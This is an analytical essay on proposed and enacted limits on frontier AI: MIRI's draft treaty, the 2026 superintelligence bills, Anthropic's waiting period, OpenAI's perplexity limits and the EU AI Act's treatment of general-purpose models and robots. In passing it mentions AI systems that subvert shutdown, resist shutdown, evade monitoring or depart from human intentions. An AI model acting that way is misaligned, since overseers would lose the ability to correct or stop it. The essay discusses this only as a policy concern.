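Like Aguirre's cap, the treaty's limits would become less effective as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume, from historical trends, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how this would weaken the treaty if its limits stayed fixed, and how far they would have to fall to keep the permitted capability constant.

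| Years after the treaty starts | Compute that would have matched a 10^24 FLOP run at the start | Training cap that keeps capability constant | Chip limit that keeps capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6 H100s |

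After one year, a developer could legally train the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3, which was three times over the cap when the treaty began. After three years, the cap would permit about 70% of the compute behind the largest Llama 3 model. The technical body could lower the cap every year, but it would also have to lower the chip limit. By the fourth year, that limit would be a fifth of an H100. MIRI says an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so governments would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong and doubt it is possible, so they propose restricting the research that makes training more efficient.

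They have two further reasons. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The second is that researchers might find a completely different way to build AI that needs few chips, and then limits on chips would hardly matter.

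Threefold a year may be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability will fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. At that rate, the cap would permit the equivalent of 2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 8 × 10^27 after three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the requirement falls several times a year, possibly by a factor of ten or more, but notes that the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. It suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, a ban on new algorithms would not restrict the main source of progress unless it also covered data.

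*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured gains in efficiency depend on training runs getting larger. A cap that stopped runs from growing might therefore slow algorithmic progress too, in which case the table would be too pessimistic. But even if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, the same cap would permit eight times as much effective compute after three years. Holding capability still for decades would probably require some limit on research.

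### What would happen to robotics laboratories

Article VIII restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts methods for spreading training across many sites and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on a specific application would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general cognitive abilities.

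Robotics laboratories often use the same learning methods as chatbot companies, so they would have trouble staying on one side of this line. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to teach a robot to fold shirts from ten demonstrations instead of a thousand. Folding shirts is a specific task, but if the method also works on language models, the laboratory has found a way to train general-purpose AI with far less data. Scher and colleagues take the fact that humans need much less data than current AI as a sign that large improvements are still possible, so they would presumably want to restrict this method. The exemption for "robotics for specific tasks" is also a better fit for a machine that picks items out of bins than for a household humanoid, which people would buy because it can do many different tasks.

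In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on research, but leaves open which research they should ban. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s' worth of capacity to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s is half the treaty's chip limit, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of its monitoring threshold, so inspectors in data centres would miss much of this work. They could more easily detect the bigger experiments researchers need to find out which ideas still work at scale. To detect the rest, governments would have to watch people and organisations. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations.

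An organisation would count as high-risk if its legitimate work resembled restricted research, and many robotics laboratories would probably qualify. They might have to register research plans, submit results before publication, and accept resident auditors and software that scans their code. As an example of a useful finding, Scher describes a scan that identifies code as restricted research because it contains a novel training algorithm. Robotics researchers often write such algorithms. Scher admits that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult, and that poorly designed restrictions could damage permitted work. Automated review might keep delays short, but it wouldn't settle whether the shirt-folding method is legal.

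A laboratory could use a new, legal method freely in small runs, but above 10^22 FLOP it would have to wait for the technical body to add the method to the whitelist.

The rules on chips could affect robot makers too. Battery-powered robots benefit from energy-efficient chips, but the draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips because they would make secret data centres easier to hide. It has no stated exception for chips that go into machines. The limit of 16 H100s also applies to total memory, as 1,280 GB, and it counts chips that are merely in the same place. If every robot in a warehouse carried an AI chip with 64 GB of memory, 21 robots would exceed the limit, and on a literal reading the warehouse would have to become a monitored facility. This is surely an accident of drafting, and negotiators could fix it in the annex that is meant to define exactly what an AI chip is.

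### Cost, authoritarianism and feasibility

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. They think this is worth it because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks that are hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Readers who find 10% plausible may well agree, but the proposal offers little to persuade those who think the risk is tiny, because it only outlines the case that advanced AI would escape control.

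Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a halt until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably tell when the next model will be dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. This is a good argument, but it exposes a weakness in their draft, which lets people keep running existing models partly because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to do much AI research. Scher now expects AI systems to do a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors might then have to monitor what models are working on, or restrict chips to running models on an approved list.

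Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. If it isn't, the treaty creates the surveillance without preventing a greater concentration of power. Scher's later paper warns more frankly that governments could use some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

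The chip controls would be easier to enforce on large clusters of chips than on small ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that TSMC needs. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor this supply chain fairly easily, and that intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a country defied the treaty, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI facilities.

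The political obstacles are greater. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with hotlines, exchanges of information and notice of large training runs. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis, but delay makes the treaty harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if algorithms keep improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would probably make controls on compute infeasible.

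### How such an agreement would end

MIRI's treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues don't set exact conditions for lifting it, but they suggest that governments might do so after researchers had spent years solving problems of AI control and experts agreed that their methods worked. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

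Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when governments should relax a cap on training compute like MIRI's. Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has served its purpose. Most instead deal with countries that want to leave early.

Finke judges a condition for relaxing the cap mainly by whether it tracks the real risk, and then by how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has no connection to the risk, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a better guide, though harder to measure. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, because it doesn't show that more powerful systems would be safe. Someone who wanted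 to keep the cap could also cause accidents deliberately.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Finke chose this so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

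This would be easier for governments to sign than MIRI's treaty, but the ban could also end much more easily, because it lapses unless governments agree to continue it, whereas MIRI's continues until both the United States and China agree to loosen it. Even five years is a long time for a fixed cap. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute, or 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, in the starting year. Finke acknowledges that a compute cap alone wouldn't pause AI development.

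Finke also considers limiting what AI systems can do instead of how much compute goes into them. Governments might prohibit systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's cognitive work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. A driving system that could do none of these things would be legal however much compute its training took, and its maker wouldn't need an exemption. But nobody has yet defined these capability levels in a way that developers couldn't get around, and governments may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict.

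## Bans and speed limits proposed in 2026

Finke considered banning AI that can do certain dangerous things, which requires a definition that developers can't get around. In autumn 2026 legislators tried to write such a definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced another in Britain. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI instead proposed ways to slow AI development. None of the four proposals targets factories, cars or household robots, but some could affect them.

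### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not released the full text, and in mid-September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed the bill as announced but not introduced. Common Dreams (2026) later wrote that they had introduced it in September. They did publish a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which mentions no exemption for narrow AI.

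The ban covers any system that meets either of two definitions of artificial superintelligence. The first is AI that equals or beats people's "cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second is AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare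 to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

### What the definitions would catch

The first definition is much broader than the word superintelligence suggests. Even Aguirre's AGI, a step below superintelligence, would have to match top experts. Sanders and Casar require only that a system match human performance over a broad range of tasks, and they don't say whether the human is an expert or an average adult. The best current models can translate, write software, summarise contracts and prove theorems, so a prosecutor could argue that they already qualify. According to Axios, OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he is right, the ban would cover a product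 already on sale, and the new agency would have to oversee its destruction.

Sanders probably doesn't intend this. On X he described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently beyond our control, which is a much stricter standard. A temporary pause on advanced AI would also be nearly pointless if the permanent ban already covered the most advanced models. But few companies would want to rely on a judge to infer his intent when the penalty could be 20 years in prison.

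It makes sense to cover systems that someone could easily modify, because otherwise a company could stop one step short of the ban and leave the last step to its customers. But a fairly small change can add a lot of ability, as it probably did when OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1-high. That change may have been easy for OpenAI, but a customer without access to the model's internals couldn't have made it. Many more people could try with a model that anyone can download. Sanders and Casar don't say who must find the change easy, or how much time and money it may take.

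The ban would not cover the fenced welding arm, which runs a fixed program, or a driverless taxi whose software can only drive. It might cover the household humanoid. Doing laundry as well as a person may not count as cognitive performance, but the language model that takes the robot's spoken orders might meet the definition, just as it might count as AGI under Aguirre's tiers. The robot's owner might only have to remove a few restrictions to use that model for legal work or programming. On a literal reading, the robot would then be an illegal superintelligence, even if it was bad at housework. The manufacturer could avoid this by using a weaker model. Whether the ban covered the warehouse robot, whose maker fine-tuned a general-purpose model, would depend on how easily someone could recover the original model's other abilities.

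The second definition is unlikely to cover a household robot, but as with MIRI's definition, no inspector could safely test whether a system meets it.

The pause might pose a greater risk to robot makers. The summary doesn't define advanced AI, so a company training a large model to drive cars couldn't tell whether it had to stop. Congress could solve this with a compute threshold or an exemption for specific applications. Either would need to be in the statute, because the agency that might otherwise clarify the rule wouldn't exist yet.

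Sanders might not want a generous exemption for automation. In October 2025 he published a Senate committee staff report that warned AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. It proposed a "robot tax" on large corporations and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. Sanders would therefore ban superintelligence and tax large corporations that automate, however simple their robots are.

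### The British bill

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up, defines the systems it covers by the danger they pose instead of comparing them with human intelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill covers systems that can seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

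This definition permits more robots. A household humanoid that speaks ten languages and knows the tax code would be legal unless it could also stop officials from doing their jobs. The definition also doesn't require a system to be general, so a narrow program that was good only at disabling emergency services' computers might count as superintelligence. People who worry mainly about national security may see this as an advantage, but it means the bill doesn't distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

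The bill would also monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence. If large training runs or powerful general-purpose models count as precursors, the models that robot makers want to license could be subject to these controls long before anyone builds the banned system.

Sobel told Parliament that AI has vast potential benefits, but that superintelligence "would not be a tool that we can leverage". He said it could improve and replicate itself and resist shutdown. His bill has little chance of becoming law, since private members' bills very rarely do without government support.

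### A waiting period before AI builds better AI

The first ability on Sobel's list, self-improvement, is also the main concern of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to develop more capable ones, which then do the same.

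Amodei doesn't want to ban every use of AI in AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his description of a spectrum of such uses. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

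Amodei proposes a waiting period after a developer finishes a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The developer couldn't use that model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the proposal would include narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a reaction that feeds itself. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

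AI already does some of the work of developing new AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and contributes to more than 90% of it. As that share grows, people have less time to study one model before it helps to produce the next. A robot that helps to build cars doesn't create the same problem, because the cars aren't used to design better robots.

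Of the proposals so far, the waiting period comes closest to stopping only one kind of automation. Once a new model had passed any required safety tests, it could run a warehouse, design a drug, do a company's accounts or write control software for a robot maker, but it couldn't yet help design its successor. The laboratory that found a better way to teach shirt-folding might have to wait a few months or use an older model if its method also improved frontier language models, whereas MIRI's treaty might make the research itself illegal.

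Most robot makers would probably be outside the rule. Anthropic's earlier framework for legislation, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A large carmaker might meet both the compute and financial conditions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also considers a company's revenue and resources.

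The waiting period would still be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide when a model is significantly more capable and which research counts as safety work. Read literally, the rule would also forbid one of Amodei's examples of harmless use, code that filters training data, because such code helps improve future models. And the developer could keep automating its research with the previous model, so the wait would slow the loop but not stop it.

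Other parts of Amodei's plan are less selective. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would also prevent robot makers from licensing it. An agency could also set capability thresholds that developers couldn't pass without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on the compute that companies use to improve their models. He would keep the ordinary liability rule that companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

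Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Based on these estimates, even a rule confined to AI research would probably slow other automation a little, because better models would reach office workers, and presumably robots, later.

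### A limit based on predicting text

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

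This line differs from Amodei's. A waiting period restricts one use of a finished model, whereas a capability limit restricts the model itself, whether its buyer wants to do AI research or run a hospital. Both companies worry about AI research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. Pachocki doubts that safety research would keep up.

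To set the limits, Altman and Brockman favour a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. Developers show a model text that it hasn't trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, is

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Lower is better.

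OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that did the mathematics, and it would be about 50% in the range where Pachocki expects the next abilities. Such a small change seems to matter a great deal, which is a little alarming and makes it hard to say in advance where a limit should go.

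Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

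| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi makes a similar point using OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart.

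According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that developers could cheat by adjusting the training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

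Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining and that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. He and Altman never proposed using perplexity alone, which weakens Kaplan's first objection. His second objection is more serious, because a company under a binding limit would have a strong reason to cheat. Kaplan would also track what models can do after training, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He would combine these measures with a waiting period.

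A perplexity limit, though, has an advantage over a compute limit in separating robots from frontier AI. A model that only drives cars would be very bad at predicting OpenAI's code, so it would stay within the limit however much compute its training used, and it wouldn't need an exemption like the one in MIRI's treaty. A household robot built on a general language model would have that model's score, so its maker would have to choose a model within the limit.

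According to IT之家's report of Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. If the EU raised its compute threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, it would miss most of the recent models from one of the two leading companies.

### Too much control, or too little

President Donald Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown in September. WLRN reports that he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

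The argument about the race has some force against a long pause by the United States alone, but it is weaker against the waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right that the wait delays automated research by about two months, it would use up only part of that lead. Opponents may reply that the lead should be larger first. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Unless opponents specify a sufficient lead, their argument rules out a slowdown at any time.

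David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to protect yourself from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said much the same about the November plan, and complained that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would control AI. The companies do have money at stake. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) observes that a company loses customers if it slows down alone, but not if its competitors slow down too, and reports that four subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to restrict improvements to their products. But a waiting period for the most capable new models would be a poor way to suppress competition, because it would burden the leaders most and give everybody else time to catch up.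 The charge fits OpenAI's proposal better, since it would have the companies agree on shared standards and, as Infobae notes, includes no referee and gives the government no role.

Other critics think the companies' plans are far too weak. Sanders compared the companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff who should brake, not just ease off the accelerator, and Casar answered Amodei's essay by promoting their ban. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI, who says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the voluntary 14-day wait. He supposes that a self-improving Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case Anthropic would add only 84 days even if it waited after every one.

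Two commentators also question how far AI companies can be trusted. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay. But he points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but expects companies to game them, and says Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another that it takes seriously.

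Lifland disagrees because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. Failing that, he would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research than rely on Amodei's case-by-case judgements of safety. Two of his colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that nobody can yet make those judgements reliably, so official approval might only make dangerous work look respectable. Like the waiting period, a cap on research compute would restrict the development of better AI. Companies could still use as many chips as they liked to run existing models in warehouses and cars, but a robot maker whose own research used a lot of compute would need to know whether the cap applied to it.

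## The European Union: general-purpose models and machinery

None of the limits that Sanders, Sobel, Amodei and OpenAI proposed in 2026 has become law. The clearest enacted line between general-purpose AI and industrial automation is in the European Union, which has had binding duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2026 it eased its AI rules for machinery and left those duties in place. A company can still train and sell a model of any size there if it meets the duties that apply, and the politicians who wanted lighter rules for machinery were trying to help manufacturers compete rather than to stop superintelligence.

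### Two sets of duties in one law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained software, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and a system is what somebody builds with it, such as a chatbot, a hiring tool or the controls of a robot. The European Parliament research briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed only the risk-based rules in 2021. The member states and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later.

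Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who release a model under a genuinely open licence can skip most of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

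The Act adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

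The threshold works much like the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but the stricter duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

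The other set of duties covers high-risk AI systems, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, policing or border control. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on data that meet quality criteria, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

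AI can be a safety component if it is meant to protect people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from a Commission draft of May 2026. Software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it qualifies because a malfunction could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide.

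In July 2026 the EU added an exclusion for AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, quality control or automation, unless its failure would endanger somebody. Software that decides which parcel a robot packs next is therefore unlikely to be a safety component, but software that decides how fast the robot's arm swings past a worker probably is. A manufacturer could arguably keep even that software from counting as a safety component by fitting a simple, separate device that always stops the arm in time, because a failure of the software would then endanger nobody.

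### Which models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily measure either, so the European Commission published a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under this test, a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

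The compute figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if their developers used self-supervision on a large amount of data. The rule of thumb for training compute shows how much data the Commission had in mind for a model of that size:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

or about 17 trillion tokens. The billion-parameter model in the first section, which trained on far less text, is more than 800 times below the threshold. The Commission had consulted on a different figure, but changed it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had built purely for research, were unrepresentative.

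The Commission put language on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It thinks no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It was more cautious about image and video generators because they usually do fewer things, but it included them because they can still produce a great variety of pictures.

The test is only an indicator. A model that meets it isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose without meeting it. The Commission's examples include these:

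| Model | Training compute | Generates a listed type of output? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No | No, if it can only play |
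| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No | No, if it can only model them |

The transcription model meets both parts of the indicator, with ten times the necessary compute, but is still too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about large models that only read text aloud, write music, make sound effects, or sharpen and repair images. Chess models, weather models and models that output only robot movements don't meet the indicator, because they generate none of the listed outputs. A robot-movement model could still count as general-purpose if it were versatile enough.

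Under this approach, the developer of a large but narrow model doesn't need anyone's permission. MIRI's draft treaty would make training that model illegal above a certain size unless the Director-General granted an exception. The disadvantage of the EU approach is uncertainty, because developers have to judge for themselves whether a model is narrow, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. That seems tolerable when a wrong guess leads to late paperwork and perhaps a fine, but it would be much less so under a law with 20-year prison sentences, like the one Sanders and Casar propose.

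### When a robot maker becomes a model provider

Many robot makers will adapt an existing model instead of training their own, which usually doesn't make them legally responsible for the result. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

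A robot maker modifying a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would cross the Commission's threshold only if it used more than 10^24 FLOP of its own. Fine-tuning usually takes a much smaller share of the original compute. The one exception Heim and Koessler give is Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took six times the share the Commission allows. One small model is weak evidence, but it suggests that robot makers could cross the threshold sooner than most other customers. The Commission expects few companies to cross it at present and more to do so later.

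A company whose modification passes the threshold has to document only the modification and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. A robot maker in that position must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties, including testing for systemic risks that have little to do with robots.

The rule is stricter when an AI company keeps its training compute secret. If a robot maker can't find out or estimate the figure, its limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For example, if the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a robot maker that knew this could use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, but one that didn't could use only about a ninetieth as much.

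A robot maker can also become a provider without modifying the model. If an AI company supplies a model on the clear condition that nobody distributes or uses it in the EU, and a robot maker sells a robot containing that model in the EU anyway, the robot maker takes on the duties for the model. A company that builds both the model and the robot has those duties even if it never sells the model separately, because the Commission treats selling the robot as putting the model on the market.

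### The dispute over machinery

How the Act's high-risk duties apply to a manufacturer depends on which section of Annex I lists the product's safety law. The duties apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, such as those on toys, medical devices and radio equipment. For products covered by Section B laws, such as the one on civil aviation, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU instead writes matching requirements into the sector's own rules. The original Act listed machinery in Section A.

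Manufacturers already had to show that their machines were safe under machinery law, and they argued that the AI Act would add a second layer of checks and costs. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, sided with them. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports that he promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework" of AI regulation. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* reports that his Social Democratic coalition partners disagreed, and that some of their lawmakers urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose the change.

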